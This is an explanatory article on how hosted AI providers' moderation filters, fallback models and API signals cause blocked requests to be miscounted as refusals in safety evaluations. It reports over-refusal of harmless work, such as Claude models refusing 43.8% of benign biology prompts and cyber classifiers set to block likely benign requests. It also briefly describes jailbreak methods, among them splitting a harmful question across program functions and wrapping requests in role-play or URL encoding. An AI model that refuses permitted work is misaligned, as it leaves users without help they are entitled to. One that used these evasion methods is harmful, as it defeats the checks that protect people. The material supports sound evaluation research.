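# Blocked responses from hosted AI models and how they bias safety evaluations

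## How a request can be stopped before a hosted model answers

Most people who use or test a large language model reach it over the internet through a company that runs it, so it is called a hosted model. Their program sends a prompt to the company's interface (an API) and gets a reply. Testers do not control what else runs on the company's servers. Many companies run moderation filters, which can block a prompt before the model answers it or withhold the answer. A safety evaluator then has no reply to grade and must decide how to count the request. That decision can change the published safety figures substantially.

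When an evaluator sends a test prompt asking how to purify a restricted chemical, the model may answer with the steps. It may instead refuse, perhaps explaining why and offering to describe the chemistry in general terms. A third possibility is that the evaluator receives only an error, an empty message or a fixed notice. This is a platform-level block, or block for short, which means that the provider's moderation layer stopped the request or the reply and no complete message from the model reached the evaluator.

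### Three layers between the prompt and the reply

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) traced refusals to three layers: an input classifier, the model itself and an output filter.

The prompt first goes through an input classifier, a separate program that scores it against categories of forbidden content. The classifier is often a smaller language model used only for this task. Microsoft's Azure cloud service runs each prompt through several classifiers, which rate its severity for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. If a rating is at a level that the customer's settings filter, the customer gets an error. In the simplest version of this design, a blocked prompt never reaches the model, so the error gives no information about how the model would have responded.

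Newer designs can block a request after the model has processed the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The system first screens all traffic with a probe, a classifier that uses very little compute and reads the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text). Only suspicious exchanges go on to a stronger check that uses more compute. Because the probe relies on activations, the model must start processing a prompt before the probe can flag it. An outside evaluator cannot tell whether the model had processed a blocked prompt.

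The model receives only prompts that pass the input check, so only those prompts can get a refusal written by the model. Providers train their models to decline harmful requests, and an evaluator can read and grade these refusals like any other output.

The reply then has to pass the output filter. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier version of Anthropic's system, whose output filter checks the reply while it is still streaming to the user. After every token (a word or piece of a word), the filter estimates the chance that the finished reply will be harmful, and it stops the stream once the estimate crosses a threshold. The user keeps the text that has already arrived. In one round of testing, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged the text.

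Other services withhold the text. Microsoft usually returns no text when its filter catches a reply that is not streamed. OpenAI may delay the stream for a user it suspects of breaking its policies while it runs extra checks, and it sends no tokens if a check fails. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the filter on Gemini models removes the blocked reply and gives the model no feedback. In all these cases, the model may have written something that the evaluator cannot read. An output block is weak evidence that the model had begun to comply, since a flat refusal contains little that a filter would catch, but an input block is no evidence of compliance.

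Cunningham and colleagues also tried replacing the separate input and output filters with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt alone, then checks the reply together with the prompt as the reply is generated. Attackers had learned to get past the input classifier by splitting a harmful question into harmless-looking fragments across the functions of a computer program, then having the model reassemble and answer it. With an exchange classifier, the same program produces both input blocks and output blocks.

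Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes an option that lets customers have a blocked request retried automatically on another Claude model. The answer then comes from the second model, and an evaluator who overlooks this will attribute it to the first.

A request can also be blocked because of the sender's earlier requests. OpenAI sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by risk. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk ones gets an error and a warning email, and if it continues past a set period, usually seven days, it loses access. Sending several hundred harmful test prompts looks a lot like the behaviour this rule targets, so the earlier prompts in a test might cause later ones to fail. By contrast, when Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered.

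### Why providers put filters around a model

A filter is easier to change than a model. In the system that Sharma and colleagues built, the classifiers learn from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules on what content to allow and what to restrict. To cover a new danger, the developers can edit the rules, use a language model to write new training examples, and retrain the classifiers without changing the hosted model.

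On 12 June 2026, the US government put export controls on two new Anthropic models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards of one of them, Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the government had lifted the controls by 30 June. The new classifier also raised more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.

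In August, Anthropic loosened a different filter, its biology classifier. It rewrote the biology rules and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Someone who asked Fable 5 everyday biology questions in July and again in late August would probably have measured quite different behaviour under the same model name. Google, by contrast, does not update its configurable content filters for model versions it has already released.

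Filters also let a provider restrict one field heavily and leave the rest of the model open. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work, and gave everyone else Fable 5. It set Fable 5's cyber classifiers to block some requests that were probably benign, as a "safety margin" so that fewer harmful ones would get through. The first biology filter was broader and blocked almost all biology queries at launch. OpenAI runs extra safeguards on its most capable cyber models, and its *Cybersecurity checks* warns that they may occasionally flag legitimate security research.

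Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical-weapons classifiers against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety measures. The system refused 14% of the attempts without classifiers and over 95% with them. On ordinary traffic, the classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. These figures count blocks as refusals, which is sensible for measuring how well the whole system resists jailbreaks.

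Some blocks have little to do with danger. Anthropic stops requests that could help to build competing AI models, which its commercial terms restrict. It also stops requests for the model to write out its internal reasoning. A Google filter stops replies that may be reciting existing sources.

Legal duties are the least documented of the motives. Google blocks child sexual abuse material with a filter that customers cannot switch off, probably because distributing such material is a crime in most countries. Under its copyright commitment, Microsoft promises to defend customers against infringement claims, but it may require them to run its filter for copied source code to qualify. The export controls of June 2026 led more directly to a new filter, although by Anthropic's account the order restricted who could use the models and did not require a classifier.

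### From replies to a rate

A safety evaluation needs a set of prompts, a program that sends each one to the model through the API, a grader that labels each reply, and a rate calculated from the labels. Jordan pooled 7,664 prompts from ten public test collections: 5,914 harmless, 1,149 controversial and 601 harmful. Jordan sent each prompt once to each of six models, in a fresh conversation each time, for a total of 45,984 conversations. The graders were two language models from companies other than the maker of the model under test. They received only the request and the reply, and labelled the reply as complied, partial, refused or asking for clarification. A prompt counted as refused only if both graders labelled the reply as refused. A human also labelled 100 replies without seeing the graders' labels, and matched them in 91% of the cases where the two graders agreed.

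A cheaper kind of grader searches the opening of the reply for stock refusal phrases, but the refusal rates it produces can be much too high or too low. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, often opens with such a phrase and then answers anyway, and phrase matching gave it a refusal rate of 32.8% where Jordan's two graders found 20.9%. Anthropic's Opus 5 tends to open its refusals conversationally, and phrase matching gave it a rate of 7.0%, compared with 11.5% from the two graders.

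Four rates come up again and again in published evaluations.

| Rate | Definition | Which direction is good |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Share of requests that the grader labels as declined | High on harmful prompts, low on harmless ones |
| Compliance rate | Share of requests that the grader labels as fulfilled | Low on harmful prompts, high on harmless ones |
| Attack success rate | Share of harmful requests that obtain harmful content | Low |
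| Over-refusal rate | Share of harmless requests that the model or service declines | Low |

Refusal and compliance rates may not add up to 100%, because some answers are partial. Partial answers may be getting more common because OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give "safe completions", meaning the most helpful answer that is still safe, instead of refusing outright. Attack success is a stricter measure than compliance, since a model can agree to help and then write something useless. Cunningham and colleagues counted a reply as harmful only if it met at least half as many items on a checklist of technical details as the reply of a model without safeguards.

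A refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing which prompts produced it. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a convenient example because Jordan recorded no input-classifier blocks for it. It did well on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, refusing 98.4% of them, and on XSTest, refusing only 1.6% of harmless prompts that look unsafe. It did badly on FalseReject, a newer and harder collection of harmless prompts, refusing 45.2% of them.

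### One run of 100 prompts, three refusal rates

Calculating any of these rates requires a reply to grade. Suppose an evaluator sends 100 prompts to a hosted model. The provider's filters block 20, the model writes a refusal to 40, and it answers the other 40.

| What the evaluator does with the 20 blocks | Calculation | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as refusals | (40 + 20) / 100 | 60% |
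| Drops them from the data | 40 / 80 | 50% |
| Keeps them in the total but does not count them as refusals | 40 / 100 | 40% |

Evaluators who care about what users experience will lean towards 60%, since a user who got an error got no help. Those studying how the model behaves when its own text comes through will prefer 50%. A script can produce the 40% by accident if it divides by the number of prompts sent and the grader finds no refusal in an empty reply.

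The compliance rate also changes, but by less. It is 50% if the evaluator drops the blocks and 40% otherwise. In the last row of the table, refusals and compliance are both 40%, so a reader who has both figures can notice that a fifth of the run is missing, but one who has only the refusal rate cannot tell how it was calculated. Which way of counting makes the system look best depends on the prompts. A 60% refusal rate looks like the best of the three scores if the 100 prompts were harmful and the worst if they were harmless.

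## What providers send back when they block a request

In the example run of 100 prompts, the evaluator knew that filters had blocked 20. A real evaluator has to work that out from the provider's responses, and each provider marks its blocks differently.

The HTTP status and the stop reason help identify a blocked request. The HTTP status is a code that the server attaches to every response, where 200 means the request succeeded and 400 means the server rejected it. The stop reason, which Microsoft and Google call the finish reason, records why the text ended, for example because the model had finished or had reached the maximum length. Several providers also use it to report a block.

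| Provider and date | What stopped the request | HTTP status | Signal | Text returned | Reason given | Can the customer change the filter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, Nov 2025 | Input filter | 400 | Error code `content_filter` | None | Content filter | Yes, on certain models |
| Azure, Nov 2025 | Output filter | 200 | Finish reason `content_filter` | Usually none if not streamed | Content filter | Yes, on certain models |
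| Google Gemini, July 2026 | Input filter | 200 | `blockReason` in `promptFeedback` | None | Prohibited content, "other" or unspecified | Not for prohibited content |
| Google Gemini, July 2026 | Adjustable output filters | 200 | Finish reason `SAFETY` | None | Harm category, with scores | Yes |
| Google Gemini, July 2026 | Fixed output filters | 200 | Finish reason `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` or `SPII` | None | Type of content | No |
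| Anthropic, Nov 2026 | Classifier, before any output | 200 | Stop reason `refusal` | None | One of five categories, or none | No, Anthropic sets it for each model |
| Anthropic, Nov 2026 | Classifier, during the reply | 200 | Stop reason `refusal` | Part of the reply, if streamed | One of five categories, or none | No, Anthropic sets it for each model |

Only the first row, for Azure's blocked prompts, has an error status, so a script that detects blocks by counting errors would miss all the others.

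### Azure and OpenAI

When Azure's filter blocks a prompt, the API returns an HTTP 400 error with the code `content_filter`. When the filter blocks a reply, the API returns status 200 because the request has already succeeded, and it gives `content_filter` as the finish reason. A program usually handles these cases in different places, since a 400 error tends to interrupt it, while a filtered reply arrives as a normal response with the text missing. An evaluator who checks only the finish reason will count blocked replies but miss blocked prompts.

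What Azure blocks depends partly on the customer's settings. Microsoft rates text as safe, low, medium or high in severity. Text rated safe always gets through, but on certain models customers can adjust how the filter treats the other levels, separately for prompts and replies. Microsoft's definition of medium-severity violence includes historical references to the Holocaust that do not endorse it, although its list of safe contexts also includes history. A harmless history question in an over-refusal test might therefore pass under one customer's settings and be blocked under another's.

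Azure also has an optional filter for jailbreaks, which returns yes or no instead of a severity level. It checks for attempts to get around the system's rules, such as giving the model a new persona or asking it to reply in code. One of Microsoft's examples is a user who wants to talk only in URL encoding, the format that web addresses use for special characters. Many jailbreak tests wrap a harmful request in this kind of role-play or encoding. With the filter on, the role-play or encoding alone could trigger a block, even if the request is harmless.

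Microsoft trained and tested its four main harm filters on eight languages, and warns that quality may vary in others. If a test in Swahili produces fewer blocks than the same test in English, the filter may work less well in Swahili.

OpenAI's own API also reports policy blocks as errors. Some of these blocks depend on the sender's earlier requests, so an error can be poor evidence about the prompt that triggered it. Customers can also reach OpenAI's models through Azure, where Microsoft's filters apply. An evaluator who moves a test from one service to the other has to look for different signals and may get a different number of blocks.

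### Google's adjustable and fixed filters

Google reports its blocks inside ordinary responses. If a filter stops the prompt, the response has no candidates (Google's term for replies), and its `promptFeedback` field contains a `blockReason`. Google lists three possible reasons. `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` usually means child sexual abuse material. `BLOCKED_REASON_UNSPECIFIED` gives no explanation. `OTHER` covers everything else, possibly including prompts in a language that Gemini does not support, so a prompt blocked for this reason may contain nothing dangerous.

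If a filter stops the reply, the finish reason identifies the filter. `SAFETY` comes from the filters that customers can adjust, which cover hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` and `SPII` (sensitive personally identifiable information) come from filters that customers cannot change. `RECITATION` means the reply may have been repeating an existing source. In each case, a Python script that reads the reply gets `None`.

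The adjustable filters give each reply two scores per category, for how likely it is to be harmful and how severe the harm would be. By default, the API blocks the reply if either score reaches the customer's threshold. Google's web console uses only the likelihood score. Its most lenient blocking setting would therefore let through a reply with low likelihood and high severity, while the matching API setting would block it.

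In one sample from Google's documentation, a standing instruction tells Gemini 3.5 Flash to be as mean as possible, and the prompt asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. With all four filters at their strictest setting, the harassment filter scored the likelihood of harm at 0.72, which counts as medium, and blocked the reply. The reply's severity was also medium, so it would have passed at the setting that blocks only high scores. Google gives the same sample in another programming language with an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose reply scored 0.0003 for likelihood and passed. The filter scores the model's reply, so the same prompt can be blocked in one case and not in another.

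Evaluators cannot safely rely on the default threshold because Google's documentation contradicts itself about what it is. In one place, the default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models is `OFF`, which would produce no `SAFETY` blocks. In the instructions for sending a plain web request, the default is to block medium scores and above, which could produce many. The simplest solution is to set all four thresholds explicitly.

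Two settings, `OFF` and `BLOCK_NONE`, stop the adjustable filters from blocking. Only `BLOCK_NONE` still returns the scores, which makes it more useful for research because the evaluator can read each reply and also see whether a stricter setting would have blocked it. Google restricts access to `BLOCK_NONE`, so not every evaluator can use it. Neither setting removes the fixed filters, and both probably have little effect on blocked prompts, since none of the three reasons Google lists for blocking a prompt belongs to an adjustable filter.

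### Anthropic's "refusal" can mean a block

When one of Anthropic's classifiers stops a request, the API returns status 200 with the stop reason `refusal`. This name can mislead evaluators, because it usually marks a platform-level block and the model may not have written a refusal. If the block comes before any output, the response contains no text.

The `stop_details` field gives the policy area. The categories are `cyber`, `bio`, `frontier_llm` (help with building competing AI models), `reasoning_extraction` (requests for the model's internal reasoning) and `general_harms`. Anthropic warns that harmless work can also trigger most of these. The category can be empty if the block fits none of the five. The response may include a short explanation, but Anthropic can change its wording, so scripts should not search it for particular phrases.

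This level of detail is fairly new. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* showed a response with a stop reason but no `stop_details`. Logs in that format can show that a classifier intervened, but not whether the block was for biology or cybersecurity.

The documentation is less clear about refusals that the model writes itself. According to the November 2026 version of the same guide, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, these arrive as ordinary text, and only a classifier produces the stop reason `refusal`. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, from June 2026, gives that stop reason to both model-written refusals and classifier blocks, and tells developers to use the category to see which classifier was responsible. The November version is probably the better guide because it is newer and covers more models. For logs from the summer of 2026, though, an evaluator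 should not assume that every `refusal` without a category was a block.

Anthropic rejects some requests before this point, returning a 400 error if they fail its input checks, which include a copyright check.

Developers often send large tests as a batch, a file of requests that the provider processes asynchronously. If a classifier stops one of these requests, Anthropic still marks its result as "succeeded", with the stop reason `refusal`. A batch could therefore show a 100% success rate even if classifiers stopped every request.

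The same signal appears when customers use Claude through other companies' cloud services, including Google Cloud, Microsoft Foundry and Amazon Bedrock. Bedrock also uses the `stop_details` field for Claude refusals. Testing software can rename the signal. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), converts the stop reason `refusal` to `content_filter`, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*. Someone who searches an Inspect log for "refusal" could therefore wrongly conclude that Claude's classifiers never intervened.

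### Partial replies and who pays for them

When a classifier cuts off a streamed Claude reply, the stop reason indicating the block comes near the end of the stream, after the program has received the partial text.

Anthropic tells developers to discard the text a model produced before its response was cut off. That makes sense for a chatbot, since half an answer could mislead a user, but an evaluator should keep the text because it is the only direct evidence of how the model had begun to respond. It may not be enough to grade, though. In Anthropic's sample, it is just "Hello..".

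A block can also make later turns in the conversation fail. Anthropic says that after a block, developers must remove or rephrase the message that caused it, or clear the history, because otherwise the refusals will continue. If a classifier stops the third turn of a ten-turn test and the script continues with the same history, the remaining seven turns may also fail, leaving eight blocks in the log with a single cause.

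If Anthropic blocks a reply that has already started, it charges for the prompt and the text it has sent. If it blocks the request before any output, it charges only in the `bio`, `frontier_llm` and `reasoning_extraction` categories. This charge is meant to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and Anthropic chose these three categories because it measured few false positives in them as of September 2026. The cyber and general-harm classifiers presumably produce more false positives, so a block from one of them is weaker evidence that the prompt was dangerous.

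Even when blocked requests are free, they count towards the customer's rate limit, which caps how much the customer can send in a given period. A test with many blocks can therefore reach the limit, causing further requests to fail.

### When another model answers

On the API, Anthropic automatically retries a blocked request on another Claude model, which it calls a fallback, only if the developer opts in. Developers can name up to three fallback models or choose the "default" setting, in which Anthropic picks a model based on the category of the block. Some categories, such as `reasoning_extraction`, have no recommended fallback, so the request stays blocked.

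Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists the permitted combinations as of October 2026.

| Requested model | Permitted fallback models |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |

In Anthropic's chat product, by contrast, automatic switching is on by default, and the user sees a notice when it happens, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. A test prompt typed into the chat page may therefore get an answer from an older model, while the same prompt sent through the API without a fallback request gets the block.

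An evaluator can find out which model answered from the API response, which has a `model` field for the model that produced the reply and a marker showing where one model took over from another. With streaming, the second model may take over partway through and continue from the first model's partial text. The stream's opening message gives only the requested model, so a script that reads nothing else will wrongly credit the whole reply to that model. Without streaming, Anthropic drops the partial text and the second model starts over.

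Once a conversation has switched to the fallback model, Anthropic sends later requests in that conversation straight to that model for about an hour, if those requests also have fallback enabled. These replies have no marker because no classifier stopped anything on that turn, so the evaluator has to check the `model` field in every reply. Anthropic recognises the conversation by a fingerprint of its earlier content, so if an evaluator repeats a prompt to see how much the answers vary, the repeats might also go straight to the fallback model without testing the requested one.

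Fallback can also fail under load. If the second model is over its rate limit or too busy, the API returns the original block. A script that sends hundreds of requests at once could therefore record more blocks than one that sends them slowly, even with the same prompts and settings.

The response can also depend on which cloud service hosts the model. UK AISI says that Inspect's fallback option works only on Anthropic's own API. On Bedrock, Azure and Vertex (Google's cloud service for AI models), Inspect ignores the option and prints a warning. The same test script could therefore collect answers from Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's API and blocks on the other services.

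When evaluating the safety of one model, it is usually best to leave fallback off. Otherwise, the prompts that matter most are the most likely to go to a different model.

### What "with fallback" means for Claude Opus 5.5

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs its tests with fallback on and notes this in the model's name. On its page *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, the label stands for "Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort, Default Fallback". "Max effort" is the setting that lets the model reason for longest, but the page does not define "default fallback". It gives a score of 58 on the company's Intelligence Index, which combined ten tests at the time.

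Artificial Analysis (2026) had explained the term three weeks earlier, in its 1 September results for Claude Fable 5.1. It described "default" as Anthropic's server-side setting, which sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. Anthropic permits the same two fallback models for Opus 5.5, so the score of 58 almost certainly combines answers from Opus 5.5 with answers from one or both older models.

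It is harder to say how much the older models contributed. For Fable 5.1, they produced about 4% of the output tokens. For Fable 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in June that fallback occurred in about 8% of tasks, mostly on science questions, and quoted Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions. The drop from 8% to 4% does not show that Fable 5.1 had fewer blocks, because the first figure is a share of tasks and the second is a share of tokens. A long task may use many tokens but include only one short fallback. No corresponding figure appears beside Opus 5.5's score.

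Fallback would usually raise the score compared with counting blocked questions as wrong, because an older model gets a chance to answer them. It probably lowers the score compared with running Opus 5.5 without filters, since the older models are weaker. Fallback may not be better than a block on AA-Omniscience, one test in the index. That test's main score deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer, so if a block counted as declining, a wrong answer from the fallback model would lower the score more than the block would.

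## Telling a block from a refusal and from a failed call

An evaluator can identify many blocks from the fields that providers return, but must also label responses whose fields are missing or contradictory. Every response falls under one of five outcomes.

| Outcome | What the evaluator receives | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | A complete reply that does at least part of what the prompt asked | The model wrote the reply and finished normally |
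| Model-written refusal | A complete reply that declines the request | The model wrote the reply and finished normally |
| Block | An error, no text, a fixed notice or part of a reply | A filter stopped the request or the reply |
| Technical failure | An error, no text or part of a reply | The cause had nothing to do with the content, such as a busy server, a timeout or a token limit |
| Empty reply of unknown cause | No text, or only a notice that could have come from the model or a filter | Nothing in the response settles the cause |

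Only answers and model-written refusals need a grader, since telling them apart means reading what the model wrote. A script can usually assign the other labels from the way the request ended.

A response should count as a block only if there is positive evidence that a filter acted. An empty reply is not enough, because a software bug can also produce one. This rule will leave some real blocks labeled as unknown, but that is better than guessing, because readers can recalculate the refusal rate with the unknowns counted either way. If the guesses were recorded as refusals, readers couldn't tell which ones were wrong.

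### Cases that are hard to label

A fixed notice can read exactly like a refusal from the model. Yoshioka (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, described an example on Microsoft's support forum. The prompt was a single word, どら焼き (dorayaki, a sweet filled Japanese pancake). Azure returned "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request." and marked the response as incomplete, although Yoshioka had reportedly turned off all the content filters. Azure replied normally when the first two characters were written in a different Japanese script.

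A support moderator blamed the model's own refusal behaviour, but in the same answer also mentioned guardrails that silently block prompts, which sound more like a filter. The incomplete status also suggests a filter, since a response should be marked complete once the model has finished writing a one-sentence refusal. Yoshioka's script printed only the text and the status, not the reason the response was incomplete, so the safest label is "unknown".

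A classifier can also block a reply after the model has streamed useful text, such as three steps of a five-step answer. Anthropic adds no refusal message in this case and still reports token usage, so a script that checks only for text or tokens would label the response an answer. If the three steps are harmful, the attack has partly succeeded, so the evaluator should record the block and grade the partial text separately.

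Blocks can be harder to notice when the model is working as an agent. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, a block ends the turn and leaves the session idle, so a script that waits for the session to go idle could record the blocked task as finished.

A reply cut off by a token limit is a technical failure, even if it stops at the same point where a classifier would have stopped it. A model that reasons before it replies can use up the whole limit before writing any visible text. For example, if the limit is 2,000 tokens and the response has 2,000 reasoning tokens, no text and a stop reason for maximum length, the evaluator set the limit too low, and raising it should fix the problem. These failures may be more common on borderline requests, since a model might reason for longer about them than about plainly harmless ones.

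*Gemini 3.0/2.5 API returns HTTP 200 with empty content*, a post by Haojia_Gu on Google's developer forum, reports a similar case that does not fit this explanation. The response had status 200 and about 1,500 reasoning tokens but no text. Its finish reason was `STOP`, which normally means that the model finished on its own. A token limit or one of Google's adjustable filters should have produced a different finish reason.

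Haojia_Gu suspected that the model had stopped after reasoning, or that the client software had misread the response. Another forum user also got empty replies after asking Gemini to transcribe the text on a herbarium sheet (a mounted plant specimen). This user called the API directly, which makes a fault in the client software less likely. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time. A forum reply suggested loosening the safety settings, but neither user reported whether that helped. The cause of these empty replies is unconfirmed, and counting them as refusals would imply that Gemini had refused to transcribe a plant label.

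The same problem can affect a whole benchmark. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 models to act as content moderators and label offensive posts. They excluded two of OpenAI's open-weight models for refusing too often. On 1,400 posts, gpt-oss-120B "refused" 816 times (58.3%) and gpt-oss-20B 1,286 times (91.9%).

Dong and colleagues attributed these failures to safety training. But the most common failure was an empty or null reply, which a token limit, a formatting error or a filter at the company hosting the models could also have produced, and they reported no stop reasons or token counts. Their second task, which tested the same 2,000 posts under four sets of moderation rules, suggests that safety training is an incomplete explanation. The smaller model failed on about 94% of the posts under three of the rule sets but on only 33% under the fourth, and the larger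 model's failure rate ranged from 13% to 46%. Offensive content alone cannot explain these differences, because the posts did not change. The rules may have affected how long the models reasoned or how willing they were to do the task. Unless the original logs contain more detail, the empty replies belong in the unknown group.

### Server errors reported as a 42% refusal rate

Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four models through the same security test 100 times each. An early draft reported a 42% refusal rate for Claude Sonnet 4. Erdem later checked the full logs and found that all 91 events recorded as refusals were server errors. Anthropic's service had been short of capacity and had returned HTTP status 529 with the code `overloaded_error`. These errors affected 8% of the 1,135 calls to Claude and cut short 39 of its 100 runs.

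The script caused the mistake by giving refusals and API errors the same label, `REFUSED`. If the label appeared in the first two steps of a run, the script told the model that the test was authorised. If it appeared later, the script ended the run. Neither response helps when the server is overloaded, in which case the script should wait and try again.

The errors also clustered. After a step labelled `REFUSED`, the next step got the same label 87.8% of the time, so someone who trusted the labels could easily have concluded that Claude rarely changed its mind after refusing.

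Erdem had a safeguard against failed calls. If every step in a run had the label `UNKNOWN`, the software treated the run as a total API failure, deleted it, and repeated it. The overload errors had a different label, so they did not trigger the safeguard.

In the corrected results, none of the four models kept refusing after the script replied with its message about authorisation. The results don't count earlier refusals, so the models may have refused at first. The correction removed the entire 42%, and checking the status code would have prevented the mistake.

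### Why RefusalBench attributes Claude's refusals to the access path

*RefusalBench*, from May 2026, measures how often models refuse biology research prompts. Its 141 prompts form 47 groups of three. The prompts in each group describe the same task at different levels of risk: benign, borderline and dual-use (useful for research but also for causing harm). The researchers sent each prompt five times to each of 19 models. In the tables for the frozen version 1.1, refusal rates range from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. One passage in the accompanying text gives 0.6% and 94.9% instead, so anyone citing the benchmark should name the version. The figures below are from version 1.1.

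| Risk level | Four Claude models | Other companies' models |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 43.8% | 12.9% |
| Borderline | 93.1% | 16.5% |
| Dual-use | 100% | 25.2% |

The researchers attributed this gap to Anthropic's access path, which includes the model and any filters around it. They based much of their argument on how uniform the refusals were. Of 2,223 Claude refusals, 2,218 (99.8%) had the same reason code, `safety_policy`. They thought this looked like a filter with a few standard refusal texts, since a model judging each request separately would presumably give more varied reasons.

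The reason code is weak evidence for this because the researchers' procedure could have made it uniform. They automatically assigned `safety_policy` to any response marked as content-filtered, without sending it to the three language models that judged the other replies. The judges could also choose that code for refusals written by the tested model, and it was the most common reason among the other companies' models too. The 99.8% figure could therefore come from blocks, model-written refusals that mention policy, or both.

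*RefusalBench* provides better evidence in its control test, which sent 15 clearly harmful prompts to every model five times each. The four Claude models refused all 300 attempts, and every refusal had the content-filter marker. In a follow-up with two of the Claude models, the great majority of refusals also had the marker. These responses were blocks regardless of their reason code.

The close match between Claude models also suggests a shared filter. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 matched on whether they refused in 697 of 703 paired trials. Some of this agreement was inevitable because both refused every dual-use prompt. But their refusal rates on benign prompts were also nearly identical, at 32.9% and 33.3%, which would be unlikely if the refusals came from each model independently.

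In the follow-up, the researchers tried four alternatives to the usual system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's prompt), including leaving it out. Overall refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the Claude models and by 27 to 87 points for three models from other companies. The researchers took this stability as a sign that a filter was acting before the model. But Claude's rates had little room to move, because both models refused every borderline and dual-use prompt in every condition. On benign prompts, Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate rose from 41.7% to 61.7% when the system prompt described the user as a credentialed researcher. Either the model or a filter that reads the system prompt could have caused this increase.

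The researchers list the reply text, response time and judges' labels as the data saved in each row, but not the stop reason, which would be the obvious way to settle the matter. This is a serious gap because they variously attribute the filtering to Amazon Bedrock, OpenRouter (a service that forwards requests to many providers) and Anthropic's own API. A stop reason of `refusal` would have pointed to Anthropic's classifiers, and a category in `stop_details` could have shown which one.

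A general Bedrock filter seems unlikely to have caused the refusals, since Amazon's Nova Pro had a refusal rate of only 0.4%, though this holds only if Nova also ran on Bedrock. The researchers are probably right that the refusals come from the access path, but their data don't show which company's filter was responsible. Because they saved the reply text, someone could still count the blocks in the main test by searching that text for the content-filter marker.

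LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* acknowledges a similar limitation in another biology benchmark, BiosecBench-Refusal, whose results do not separate the effect of the classifiers from that of the rest of the system around the model.

Failed replies caused a different problem in *RefusalBench*. The judges could label a reply "non-responsive" if it was off-topic, cut off or empty for reasons other than safety. *RefusalBench* counts these replies as refusals in its methods but leaves them out of its main results and public leaderboard. In the main test, the overall refusal rate is 31.5% with them and 30.2% without. The gap was much larger for DeepSeek R1 in the follow-up, where its refusal rate with no system prompt was 93.3% with non-responsive replies and 15.0% without. One judge had given the label to long, substantive replies that it had failed to classify.

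### Counting blocks when the evaluator runs the filter

Evaluators can tell what produced a response much more easily when they run the filter themselves. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) put a guardrail (here, an input classifier) in front of two open-weight models. When the guardrail blocked a prompt, it returned a fixed notice without passing the prompt to the model, so no response could be both a block and a model-written refusal.

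The researchers counted blocks by searching for the exact notice, then used a language model to find refusals among the remaining replies, all of which they could do with replies they had already saved. The guardrail's share of the refusals is the number of blocks divided by the total number of blocks and model-written refusals. Each test used 100 harmful prompts and the same guardrail, but the researchers varied what the guardrail could read.

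| What the guardrail read | Blocks per 100 prompts | Model-written refusals | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the harmful content | 0 | All the refusals | 0% |
| The prompt as the model received it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| A plainer version of the request, which a guardrail in real use would not have | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

Model-written refusals almost disappear in the last row because the guardrail let only two prompts through. An evaluator who looked only at these refusals might wrongly conclude that the model had become less cautious.

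Total refusals can be just as misleading. In another test, Zhang and colleagues compared two guardrails in front of the same model. The totals were similar, at 100 and 91 refusals out of 100, but the first guardrail produced 99 of its 100, while the model itself produced all 91 behind the second. Even the guardrail's share of refusals does not measure how much harm it prevented, because the model might have refused many of the blocked prompts anyway.

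These counts used an exact match because a search for similar wording or the same opening words would have counted some of the model's own refusals as blocks. Exact matching also requires knowing the notice's wording, which is easy for someone who runs the guardrail but may be impossible for someone testing a hosted model. Zhang and colleagues also tested hosted models and counted all empty replies as refusals to allow for filtering by the provider. That rule does not distinguish blocks from technical failures, but it does not affect the shares in the table, because the researchers ran those two models themselves.

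### An order for checking the evidence

Evaluators of hosted models have only the provider's response to tell them whether a request was blocked, refused or failed. The checks below start with the evidence hardest to misread. A script should stop at the first check that identifies the outcome, and should always save the complete response.

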